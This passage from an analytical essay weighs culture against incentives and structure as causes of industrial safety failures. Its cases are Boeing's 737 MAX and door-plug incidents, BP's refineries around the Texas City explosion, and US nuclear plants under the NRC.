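| Double-digit profit margins become a goal | 1997–98 | Structure, where budgets and pay depend on it |
| "Team" replaces "family" | 1998 | Culture, backed by a threat of dismissal |
| Headquarters moves to Chicago | 2001 | Structure |
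| Partners design much of the 787 | After 2003 | Structure |
| FAA delegates certification work to Boeing as an organization | 2009 | Structure, set by the regulator |
| Boeing buys back $43.1 billion of shares | 2013–19 | Structure |
| All engineers begin reporting to the chief engineer | After the 2019 crash | Structure |

Only one of these changes was mainly cultural. Several came so long after 1997 that the merger may have had little to do with them, and the FAA might well have delegated the same work to Boeing without the merger.

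### Surveys that began before the merger

Most descriptions of the old Boeing come from people who already know about the crashes. *Turbulence* is more useful because its four authors began their research in 1996, a year before the merger. Over ten years, they mailed four surveys to about 5,000 randomly chosen workers in the Seattle area and held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups.

Greenberg and colleagues report that employees' satisfaction and commitment fell sharply and their stress rose. Years after Stonecipher's speech, employees still missed the family feeling, and in 2006 one manager wrote that Boeing had lost its "moral compass". The researchers describe a culture of "fear, distrust and silence", in which employees who thought Boeing was giving away too much of the 787 felt unable to say so. The researchers date this silence to about the time of the merger.

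They published this diagnosis in 2010, before Boeing had decided to build the MAX, so the crashes can't have influenced it. But the 787 was already years late, and they were partly explaining that delay. They also did not predict crashes. In an excerpt from their 2016 follow-up book, printed in The Daily Herald's *Book explores working at Boeing*, Grunberg and Moore discuss the risks an unhappy workforce poses to innovation, quality, productivity and Boeing's long-term finances. They add that conclusive evidence of such effects is hard to find because so many other factors affect a company's results.

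The surveys also show how much morale depended on the order book. Grunberg, Moore and colleagues (2008), in *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects*, followed 525 workers through all four surveys at a company they don't name, though the dates and design match the Boeing study. By the last survey, shortly after the company's finances had recovered, most attitudes to the job and the organization had returned to their starting levels. At Boeing, the 787 was then selling faster than any previous airliner. If the merger permanently changed Boeing's culture, the survey questions didn't detect it. They were about work in general, so they may have missed what engineers thought would happen to someone who delayed a delivery over a safety concern.

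Layoffs seem to have done more harm than the new slogans. Grunberg told the Northwest Labor Press that morale suffered mainly from a "cavalier attitude to layoffs" rather than from the lean manufacturing methods Boeing copied from Toyota. Boeing had always cut jobs when orders fell, but after the merger workers saw it cut jobs as a matter of strategy. Some told the researchers, "If I'm just a number to them, then they're just a paycheck to me." Gibbons and Henderson would expect a relational contract to end this way, whatever workers thought of the new executives' values.

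Boeing's engineers and technical staff went on strike for 40 days in early 2000, which shows that they were already angry at the time. But the formal dispute was over pay and benefits, and a union bargaining over a contract has reason to mention every grievance its members hold, so we can't tell from the strike how much of their anger was about engineering standards.

### How the MAX went wrong

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

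The House committee found that cost had influenced how Boeing presented MCAS. At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. In March 2016 managers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who consented did not know about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

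Incentives alone can explain these decisions, since less training made the aircraft cheaper for airlines and easier to sell. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee listed a "culture of concealment" among five main factors, alongside production pressure, faulty design assumptions, conflicts of interest and Boeing's influence over its regulator. But like the "culture of casual compliance" at Texas City, the phrase describes a series of acts without explaining why people committed them.

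The record on MCAS also fits poorly with a culture of silence. In 2015 one of the employees acting for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, colleagues, particularly test pilots, dismissed another question about faulty readings. A different engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem, and a colleague replied that he didn't think so. People at Boeing asked the right questions, and the colleagues who dismissed them were technical staff rather than accountants. Those colleagues may have shared a belief that pilots would cope, much as many at NASA believed that foam was harmless, or they may simply have made a technical mistake.

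Boeing's structure then made the mistake harder to catch. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, relied on engineers he did not supervise. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. Teal approved the 2016 redesign, but he told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS used one sensor or could activate repeatedly, or that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to it in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

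The best evidence of Boeing's priorities comes from its factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager there and a retired naval officer, warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality, and said he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. Pierson testified that when they met in July, he said the military would halt production over such problems, and the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The first MAX crash came three months later, though the congressional committee that investigated the crashes attributed them mainly to MCAS, not to assembly-line defects. Representative Rick Larsen said in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* that managers on the MAX programme had also put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

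The committee's evidence about the merger is weaker. For this part of the report, the committee's Democratic staff relied on news coverage and on current and former employees who had contacted them after the crashes. Those employees were probably more critical than most, and even accurate memories of the 1980s can't show what caused a decision in 2013.

### The door plug, and reforms before and after it

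After the crashes, Boeing made all its engineers report to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. In 2021 it separated the staff who administer its work for the FAA from the design engineers and business units. On 5 January 2024, after these structural changes, the door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX carrying 177 people, eight of whom suffered minor injuries, according to CBS News. This suggests that structure alone does not determine safety, since Boeing should otherwise have improved soon after the changes.

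Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the door plug during a repair and closed it without putting back four bolts, any one of which would have held it. Boeing's procedures reserved this job for certain technicians, but none of them was at work when the plug was closed. Nobody documented the job, so no inspector checked it, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. In June 2025 the board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide "adequate training, guidance, and oversight" to factory workers (Michigan Public, 2025).

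Training, guidance and oversight are mostly matters of structure. The board urged the FAA to assess Boeing's safety culture, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), but did not name culture in the probable cause. A norm that paperwork could wait might explain the missing record, but investigators never learned who had closed the plug, so they couldn't ask that person why the record was missing.

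Seven weeks after the blowout, the expert panel that Congress had ordered after the MAX crashes finished its review for the FAA. It had interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA and read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and doubts among staff about whether they could report problems without retaliation. Since 2020 Boeing had urged employees to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw a lot of attention to speaking and little or none to seeking or listening.

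This could be the old culture surviving a change of structure, as the independence view predicts. But the panel also found that the change was incomplete. Managers could still retaliate against the people working for the FAA through their pay and furlough ranking. Product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of executives' annual incentive award in 2022. Experienced staff had left during the pandemic, which could have made mistakes more common under any culture. The main reform had moved engineers, but a factory crew was responsible for the missing bolts.

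Boeing has since tried to change its culture more directly. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in 2024, introduced new company values after an internal survey found that the share of employees proud to work there had fallen from 91 percent to 67 percent, according to AirlineGeeks' *Boeing Tries Culture Shift After Worker Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025). Only 42 percent had confidence in senior leaders, and employees said it was hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation, according to Airways. Boeing reported in *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) that by November 2025 the share who were proud had recovered to 79 percent and answers to every repeated question had improved, though employees still wanted leaders to listen more and teams to cooperate better.

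These are Boeing's own figures, and pride is a poor measure of safety. Morale among Boeing's workers had also improved in 2006, before the faults in the 787 programme became known.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy credited Ortberg with many safety improvements but said more was needed, according to OPB (2025). If Boeing's record improves, the new values won't be the only possible reason. The FAA says it has fundamentally changed how it oversees the company, and it accepted all 53 recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

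### Would Boeing have built the MAX anyway?

Competition explains Boeing's decision to put new engines on an old design, the 737, at least as well as the common view that accountants had taken over. Airbus launched the A320neo, a re-engined version of its own airliner, in December 2010. The following month the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to re-engine the 737 and thought a new aircraft was the right answer. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. Boeing had changed its mind by July. Re-engining would take less time and cost about $3 billion instead of $10 billion, and Airbus had made the same choice without merging with McDonnell Douglas. The share buybacks Lazonick counted began two years later, so they can't explain the decision, although he argues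 that they may have left too little money for testing and safety analysis.

Competition doesn't explain why MCAS depended on one sensor. A better link between Boeing's reorganizations and the crashes is the decline of its human factors specialists, who study how people use machines. The FAA panel calls their work on the 757 and 767 cockpits "the gold standard", and says reorganization, decentralization, downsizing and the headquarters move later eroded their influence. A strong group of them might have challenged the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS correctly and in time. Their decline also helps explain the long gap between the merger and the crashes, because a company can lose expertise for years before a project needs it. But the panel attributes the decline to administrative decisions, which are changes in structure.

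Boeing was also changing before 1997. *Turbulence* says the industry knew it as an engineers' company "until the late 1980s", a decade before the merger. Deregulation had made airlines more careful about cost, Airbus was taking market share, and in 1993 Boeing began sending staff to Japan to study Toyota's methods. *Turbulence* also calls the old company "somewhat bloated". The researchers' 1996 survey provides a baseline but not a trend, so it can't show how far Boeing's culture would have moved without Stonecipher.

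No other company is a good comparison for Boeing. Airbus has different owners and a different regulator, and no large American airliner manufacturer stayed independent. It would help to compare Boeing sites that received many McDonnell Douglas managers with sites that received few, as the study of merged advisory firms did with branches, but *Turbulence* surveyed workers only around Puget Sound. There are also too few accidents for such a comparison, because both MAX crashes resulted from the same flaw and are closer to one observation than two.

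The case is nevertheless good evidence that new management can displace an established and successful engineering culture. Employees the researchers had followed since before the merger described the change long before MCAS became known, and Stonecipher said the change was deliberate.

The Boeing case is much weaker evidence that the change of culture made the company's aircraft less safe. In the notation of the earlier test, Boeing went from f(S₁, C₁) to f(S₂, C₂). It never spent long with the old engineering culture under the new targets, f(S₂, C₁), or with the new priorities under the old structure, f(S₁, C₂), because the executives who promoted the focus on profit also set the targets and decided on the layoffs. A company that bought several plants with different histories and put them all under the same rules would come closer to separating the effects of culture and structure.

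## BP's inherited refineries before and after Texas City

By 2000 BP owned five American refineries that had come from three different firms, and it ran them all through one corporate system of targets, bonuses and reporting. They are therefore a natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control change one factor and leave others roughly fixed. The refineries should have become alike under the reflection view, but kept some of their old differences under the independence view.

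An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 led to the comparison. Operators starting up a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, and emergency valves released the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. All the dead were in or around contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the unit.

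That August the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture and oversight at its American refineries. BP appointed a panel chaired by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) presents the panel's findings and each refinery's history. BP took control of the Toledo refinery from Standard Oil of Ohio (Sohio) in 1987 and acquired the others by merging with Amoco in 1998 and ARCO in 2000.

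| Refinery | Previous owner | Opened | Capacity (barrels a day) | Plant managers, 1997–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo, Ohio | Sohio | 1919 | 150,000 | 5 |
| Texas City, Texas | Amoco | 1934 | 470,000 | 9 |
| Whiting, Indiana | Amoco | 1890 | 400,000 | 5 |
| Carson, California | ARCO | Late 1930s | 280,000 | 4 |
| Cherry Point, Washington | ARCO | 1971 | 244,000 | 2 |

### Five cultures under one logo

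The panel studied process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases rather than personal injuries such as those from slips and falls. Its members visited every refinery and held a public meeting near each one. They and their staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries, checking whether staff followed safety procedures. At Texas City the panel relied mainly on a similar audit that BP had agreed to in a settlement with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

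In May 2006 the panel also surveyed the workforce anonymously. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 responded, with response rates ranging from 65 percent at Whiting to 76 percent at Texas City. The first three columns below cover employees whose jobs probably exposed them to process hazards. The last column covers only operators, who run the equipment.

| Refinery | Culture encourages raising concerns | Workers report minor incidents | Short-term financial goals don't compromise process safety | Operators who feared challenging refinery management |
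|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | 67% | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| Texas City | 72% | 47% | 56% | 43% |
| Whiting | 87% | 62% | 69% | 16% |
| Carson | 86% | 54% | 80% | 21% |
| Cherry Point | 95% | 77% | 83% | 14% |

Baker and colleagues concluded that Cherry Point had a very positive, open and trusting environment and that Carson had a generally positive one. They found that BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. They wrote that little besides the signs and the BP logo suggested that the refineries had a common owner.

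The explosion could have lowered Texas City's scores, since the survey came 14 months later. But Toledo's scores were about as low without a comparable disaster, and documents from before the explosion describe the same problems. In 2003, BP employees from other sites audited Texas City and found a "blame" culture. In 2004, a consulting firm wrote that safety did not exist as a value in Toledo's leadership or organization.

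Contractors' answers varied much less between refineries than those of permanent staff. The share of operators who denied that their refinery's culture encouraged people to raise concerns ranged from 1 percent at Cherry Point to 30 percent at Toledo, while the share of contractors was between 7 and 12 percent at every refinery. Contractors worked around the same equipment, so the condition of the plant is unlikely to explain the operators' answers by itself. The difference probably comes more from how employees and managers at each refinery had treated one another over the years, although contractors may also have known less about what happened to employees who complained.

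### What the five had in common

At all five refineries, including Cherry Point, the panel also found a lack of operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice, and apparent complacency about serious process risks. It concluded that the whole system did not ensure that staff identified hazards adequately, inspected equipment on time or investigated near misses properly.

At Whiting, the consultants found pressure trapped between several rupture disks and the relief valves behind them. A rupture disk is a thin plate that should burst when pressure in a vessel gets too high, but pressure on its far side can prevent that. Operators had recorded the problem at seven of eight positions in every quarterly log for two years. Yet in the survey, 87 percent of the relevant staff at Whiting said the culture encouraged people to raise concerns. Encouraging people to raise concerns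 evidently did not ensure that anyone would act on the log readings.

Cherry Point's culture had drawbacks too. The panel thought the refinery was overconfident, and found it unreceptive and sometimes hostile to corporate programmes, including some meant to reduce process risks. This resembles Van den Steen's result that people who already agree have less reason to collect information. At Cherry Point, 72 percent of workers also reported pressure to work overtime out of loyalty to their units, the highest share at any of the refineries, compared with 56 percent at Texas City.

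The refineries' shared failings are limited evidence that BP, their shared owner, was the cause, because the panel studied no refineries outside BP. The panel said it was "under no illusion" that such deficiencies were limited to BP, and some of the failings may have been common throughout the industry.

### Targets, budgets and control

BP controlled its managers through annual performance contracts, which were the main factor in their bonuses. The Texas City manager's contract for 2005 had targets for recordable injuries, severe vehicle accidents, oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. Of these, only oil spills were arguably connected with process safety. All refinery workers also had a bonus scheme that counted injuries, and at some refineries it also rewarded finishing maintenance shutdowns on schedule. Counting injuries could give workers a reason not to report them, and rewarding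 on-time shutdowns could encourage them to take risks.

BP's injury rates were better than the industry average and improving, and executives took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. But an injury rate mostly counts frequent accidents that hurt one person at a time. Better driving and safer ladders can reduce it while corrosion in a pipe gets worse. Baker and colleagues found that relying on these figures gave BP false confidence, and that executives understood the mistake only after the explosion.

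Budget cuts are central to the CSB's explanation. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, the board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that BP cut fixed costs by 25 percent between 1998 and 2000 and that this harmed maintenance and infrastructure at Texas City. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports from the CSB's findings that the cuts also reduced the number of operators and the training budget, and that attempts to replace the drum that overflowed failed because of cost. Replacing the drum might have prevented the release regardless of what the operators believed about safety.

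BP disputed this. Its spokesperson said the company's own investigation had not named funding decisions as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The Baker panel thought BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety, but it lacked the evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from a safety project to save costs.

Decentralized control made these pressures harder to resist. BP gave plant managers wide discretion and clear financial goals, but no comparable guidance on process safety. It also combined data from the refineries as it passed up the company, so the data that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed how each refinery was doing. This fits Hopkins's argument that decentralized companies let production take precedence over safety.

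Short tenures probably made matters worse. Cutting an inspection saves money this year, but the damage may not appear for many years. Texas City had nine managers in about ten years, or one change every five quarters. In the andon cord example, a one-in-five chance of the manager leaving each quarter was enough to make breaking the promise in the manager's interest.

The CSB also said that BP had a "broken safety culture" (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*), so it didn't treat structure and culture as rival explanations. A bonus formula or budget challenge that applied to every refinery cannot by itself explain why Toledo and Cherry Point were so different.

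### What else differed between the refineries

Age and size don't explain the survey results well. Whiting was the oldest refinery but scored far better than Toledo and Texas City. The panel thought that Cherry Point's modest size helped managers and workers get to know one another, but Toledo was the smallest refinery and scored badly, as did Texas City, the largest and most complex.

Cherry Point also had an unusual workforce. It recruited many military veterans and local graduates, some employees had helped to build the refinery, and many considered it the best employer in the area. Its workers may have been more careful or more loyal when they arrived, as attraction-selection-attrition theory would predict. Cherry Point was also the only one of the five refineries where BP's employees had no union. The panel did not think this explained its culture, and Carson had a union that worked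 well with management.

Past investment is harder to separate from culture. Texas City's maintenance spending fell 41 percent from 1992 to 1999, and its capital spending fell 84 percent from 1992 to 2000, mostly while Amoco owned the refinery. BP inherited neglected equipment along with the workforce's habits. Workers who said that money came before safety may have been describing those budgets accurately.

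Manager turnover is the best structural alternative to inherited culture as an explanation for the differences between the refineries, because Texas City had the most managers and Cherry Point the fewest. Workers at Toledo complained that each new manager brought different priorities. But Toledo and Whiting each had five managers over the same period, and 52 percent of Toledo's operators feared challenging management, compared with 16 percent of Whiting's. Poor performance may also cause high turnover, if companies keep replacing the managers of refineries that are doing badly.

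Another possibility is that BP's system gradually eroded the culture of the refineries it acquired, and that Cherry Point's culture was better because BP had had less time to damage it. By 2006 BP had controlled Toledo for 19 years, the two Amoco refineries for about eight and the two ARCO refineries for six. Average scores on raising concerns were higher where BP had been in control for less time: 67 percent at Toledo, 79.5 at the Amoco refineries and 90.5 at the ARCO ones. The ARCO refineries also joined BP too late to go through most of the cost cutting of 1998–2000.

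Interviews at Whiting and Texas City are evidence against the view that safety culture eroded under BP. Many workers at Whiting said they felt more comfortable reporting safety problems under BP than they had under Amoco. At Texas City, distrust between the union and management began well before the merger. Some workers there still blamed safety problems on Amoco's abolition of a unionized supervisory post in 1985.

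Many people at Carson said that the refinery's safety culture had been poor for most of the 1990s. After three serious process accidents in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, made clear that he would tolerate no more and that anyone could report a concern without fear. He also got money from ARCO to fix the problems. Employees credited him with transforming the refinery, so the culture that BP acquired in 2000 was only about two years old. It seems to have survived several more years under BP's incentives, which is some evidence that culture affects safety independently of incentives and structure. But California's many inspectors also gave Carson a reason to be careful, apart from its culture.

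By 2006 Hoffman ran refining for all of BP, and the panel found that every corporate level responsible for the American refineries lacked effective process safety leadership. A manager's commitment to safety may achieve more at one refinery, with money to support it, than across a company whose contracts reward other things.

### After the explosion

BP shut the whole Texas City refinery in September 2005 as Hurricane Rita approached, and kept it closed for six months. It restarted each unit only after inspecting all the equipment in it, and told staff that anyone could delay a restart. It also promised to spend $1 billion there over five years. Managers told the panel in May 2006 that hourly workers now believed the company was serious about safety.

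The panel's staff had interviewed the hourly workers themselves a few months earlier, before the restart. In the May survey, Texas City still scored below the five-refinery average on 62 of 65 statements. One senior manager thought the old culture would start to return within six months if BP stopped its efforts. BP had changed its spending, procedures and message at the same time, so any improvement in trust is weak evidence that culture can change without structure.

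Regulators' citations are a poor way to compare the refineries' later safety, because inspectors look hardest where people have died or where local rules are strict. OSHA alleged safety violations at Texas City after the explosion, and workers at Carson said that an inspector from some agency might turn up almost any day. A more hazardous refinery could easily have fewer citations if it was inspected less often.

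In 2022 a release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, caused a fatal fire at the Toledo refinery, by then called BP-Husky Toledo. The CSB says one lesson of the fire is that companies need to learn from earlier accidents to prevent recurring failures "such as overflow of process vessels". The Texas City explosion also began with an overfilled vessel.

The fire is only weak support for the 2006 survey, in which Toledo had the weakest culture by several measures. It happened 16 years later, and a fire equally likely at any of the five refineries would have had a one-in-five chance of happening at Toledo. The fire could also reflect a failure by BP to spread what it had learned. Baker and colleagues had already criticized BP for not fully applying the lessons of accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000 to its American refineries.

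### How much the former owner explains

A rough calculation from the survey shows how little five refineries can establish. If culture came with the former owner, the two Amoco refineries should resemble each other, as should the two ARCO refineries. The share of the variation that former ownership accounts for is

1 − (variation within the two pairs) / (variation among all five),

where variation is the sum of squared distances from the relevant average. For the question about raising concerns, the variation is 153 within the pairs and 533 among all five, so former ownership accounts for 71 percent. For the question about financial goals the figure is 87 percent, but for the one about reporting minor incidents it is only 26 percent.

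Sorting the refineries at random into two pairs and one left over would account for 50 percent on average, so these figures are less impressive than they seem. There are only 15 ways to do this, and three of them fit the answers about financial goals at least as well as the real former owners do. Even if former ownership had fitted the answers best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been one in 15.

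The contrast between Texas City and Whiting, which had both belonged to Amoco and then to BP, is the best evidence that something local mattered. The two refineries differed by 15 points on raising concerns, and Texas City's operators were nearly three times as likely to fear challenging management. Neither owner's corporate rules can easily explain that gap, but differences in plant managers, budgets and equipment might. It is therefore hard to argue that a common owner produces a common culture, but the comparison does not show how much of the danger at Texas City came from the culture it inherited.

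## Nuclear plants under the same regulator

Unlike BP's refineries, which shared an owner, American nuclear plants have many owners. But they share a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which writes the safety rules, inspects every plant and can order any of them to shut down. If regulation alone determined how safely people run a dangerous plant, these plants should all have similar safety records.

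Plants under the same regulator still differ in owner, finances, reactor design and age, and in how closely the NRC watches them. Every quarter, the NRC puts each plant in one of five categories based on recent inspections and performance indicators. Plants in the best category get routine oversight. The others face extra inspections and, in the worst cases, an order to shut down. A plant that does badly therefore sees more inspectors, who may then find more faults.

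The original licensing reviews also varied in length. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other differences. Reviews tended to take longer where state governments intervened, and those interventions probably had little to do with the attitudes of the people who would run the plant. This is a correlation, but it suggests that scrutiny before a reactor opens can affect its safety record for years.

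### How far the plants differ

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, gathered performance indicators for 63 American sites, 97 percent of those then operating. One indicator was the rate of unplanned scrams, which are immediate reactor shutdowns, usually in response to unexpected conditions. Another was the number of allegations, or safety complaints, that a site's workers made to the NRC. A third was the number of findings that inspectors traced to a broad weakness, such as poor work practices or failure to fix known problems.

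Luck explains some of the spread. Even if every site had the same underlying rate of scrams, a few would have a bad year. For rare, independent events, the variance due to chance equals the average number of events, so dividing that average by the observed variance roughly estimates how much of the spread could be luck.

| Indicator in 2010 | Lowest site | Average | Highest site | Share of variance chance could explain |
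|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation | 0 | 1.05 | 5.1 | 65% |
| Allegations to the NRC | 1 | 6.03 | 66 | 8% |
| Findings traced to a broad weakness | 1 | 11.62 | 49 | 18% |

On this rough calculation, most of the variation in scrams could be luck, but allegations and inspection findings vary far too much for that. Some of their variation arises because a site with three reactors gives inspectors more to look at than a site with one, and because a single dispute can lead to many allegations.

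Differences between plants persist, although the most extreme ones do not. The highest number of allegations from any site fell from 66 in 2010 to 16 in 2011. But on most indicators, past performance has been the most consistent predictor of a plant's later performance. One New England company's nuclear plants declined for about ten years under the NRC's supervision.

This shows that common rules and inspections do not determine the outcome. But it is not evidence against the reflection view, because each owner still sets its plants' budgets, pay and reporting lines.

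### Culture surveys at 63 sites

Morrow and her colleagues, who worked for the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, also had survey data on culture from the same 63 sites. Between June and August 2010, the survey's administrators invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take part. About 48 percent responded, which left 2,876 usable responses, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the ratings of 60 statements into one culture score for each site and compared the scores with 11 indicators for 2010 and again for 2011.

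The table gives the correlations for eight of the indicators. A negative number means sites with better scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant.

| Indicator | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations to the NRC | −0.21* | −0.36 |
| Findings traced to a broad weakness | −0.39 | −0.20* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23* | −0.30 |
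| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Errors by staff | −0.36 | −0.22* |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11* | −0.31 |
| Accidents to staff | 0.01* | −0.25* |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance. Each significant correlation corresponds to 7 to 20 percent of the variation in its indicator. The weak result for staff accidents fits what BP learned at Texas City, where good injury figures had hidden poor process safety.

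The researchers also tested nine aspects of culture together, which accounted for 23 to 52 percent of the variation in most of the 2010 indicators. Those figures are too high because, with only 63 sites, nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15 percent on average. After the standard correction for this, the range is 10 to 43 percent, and the nine aspects account for little or none of the variation in most of the 2011 indicators.

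The 2010 correlations can't show whether culture or performance came first, because the indicators covered the whole year and the survey took place mid-year. The 2011 correlations are better evidence, since the outcomes followed the survey. But workers usually know whether their plant has been in trouble. If a run of breakdowns in 2009 lowered morale and the same worn equipment broke down again in 2011, low survey scores would predict the 2011 breakdowns without having caused them.

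One remedy is to ask whether the scores predict 2011 results among sites that did equally well in 2010. Morrow and colleagues did not do this, but their correlations allow an estimate. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the culture score with an indicator in 2010 and 2011, and let ρ be the correlation between the two years' values of that indicator. The correlation that remains after controlling for 2010 is

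(r₂ − r₁ρ) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − ρ²)).

The paper doesn't give ρ. If it were 0.5, the correlation would fall from −0.45 to −0.38 for chemical impurities, but from −0.27 to −0.11 for scrams. The survey may therefore predict how carefully staff look after a plant's water systems, but it is much less clear that it predicts emergencies. (This control is too strict if a good culture had already improved the 2010 figures.)

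The survey also covered more than culture. The largest group of statements, 20 of the 60, concerned management's commitment to safety, and one of them was that people "are routinely rewarded for identifying and reporting nuclear safety issues". As with other climate surveys, a worker who agrees may just be describing the bonus scheme. Other statements were about the quality of training, which is structure, or whether colleagues report problems, which is conduct. The researchers did not adjust for owner, reactor type or age, so the controls don't solve this problem.

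Workers at the same plant also disagreed a great deal. The paper's figures imply that about 94 percent of the variation in individual answers was among people at the same site, and only about 6 percent was between sites. Plants under one regulator and one industry body may have developed similar cultures, or a plant's "culture" may be an average across departments that have little in common.

Morrow and colleagues say that their data can't establish cause. The study is good evidence that culture scores carry some information about how a plant is doing, but weak evidence that raising the scores would make the plant safer.

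### Changing the owner's incentives

The sale of about half of America's reactors, mostly around 2001, is a better test of incentives. The sellers were utilities whose regulated prices let them recover their costs, so a shutdown did them limited harm. The buyers were independent producers that sold electricity at market prices and lost a lot of money whenever a reactor stopped. Some policymakers feared that companies chasing profits would neglect safety.

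Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not. For instance, if scrams fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the others, the estimated effect of a sale would be 0.2 fewer scrams a year. Subtracting one change from the other removes any trend that affected the whole industry, including any tightening of the NRC's rules.

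If anything, safety seems to have improved. Hausman found declines in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, although unsafe events are so rare that the estimates are imprecise. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that generation at the sold plants rose by 10 percentage points over the same period. Hausman attributes the improvement to better management and maintenance under the new owners, because the faults that endanger a reactor also tend to keep it shut.

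The safety result is less certain than the output result. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, and the disagreement concerns only one of her measures. But an effect that depends on two years of data is weak evidence that market incentives made the plants safer.

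If safety improved, incentives can change it within a few years under the same regulator. If it did not, a change in incentives large enough to raise output sharply left safety roughly where it was, perhaps because of the NRC's rules or the workforce's habits. However, new owners can bring in new managers and expectations along with the new incentives, so even a large improvement in safety would not separate the effect of culture from that of incentives.

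Hausman notes that an owner's interest in avoiding shutdowns depends on future profits and on a regulator willing to impose shutdowns. The owner of a plant that is about to close has little to lose and might skip repairs. The same reasoning applied to the andon cord, where the manager's time in the job played the part that the reactor's remaining life plays here. The law also limits companies' liability, so they don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Nobody can tell from a few years of scrams how likely a catastrophe is.

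### Cost cutting at Millstone and a hole at Davis-Besse

The threat of a shutdown did not prevent safety from declining at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the mid-1980s its owner, Northeast Utilities, set out to become the cheapest supplier of electricity in New England. MacAvoy and Rosenthal follow the company over the next ten years in *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety*. Managers had to run ageing nuclear operations on ever tighter budgets, equipment and procedures failed more seriously, and the NRC took increasing action against the company. Meanwhile, earnings, the share price and executives' pay rose. In 1996 the NRC required the Millstone reactors to stay shut until the company had fixed their problems, and Northeast's generating business was later broken up and auctioned.

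As at Texas City, managers could gain from cuts immediately and leave before the consequences arrived. This incentive explains the decline without shared beliefs. MacAvoy and Rosenthal discuss whether tying pay to cost control created the risk of a shutdown, and the sequence of events is consistent with this. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), an advocacy group that often criticizes the industry, puts more weight on how the plant treated people who raised problems. It names Millstone and Davis-Besse, in Ohio, as plants that had severe safety problems because managers ignored workers' concerns or retaliated against those who raised them.

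These explanations are compatible. A manager with no money for repairs has a reason to resent an engineer who keeps finding problems. But as in the reporting game, staff who have learned to keep quiet may stay silent even after the company restores the budget.

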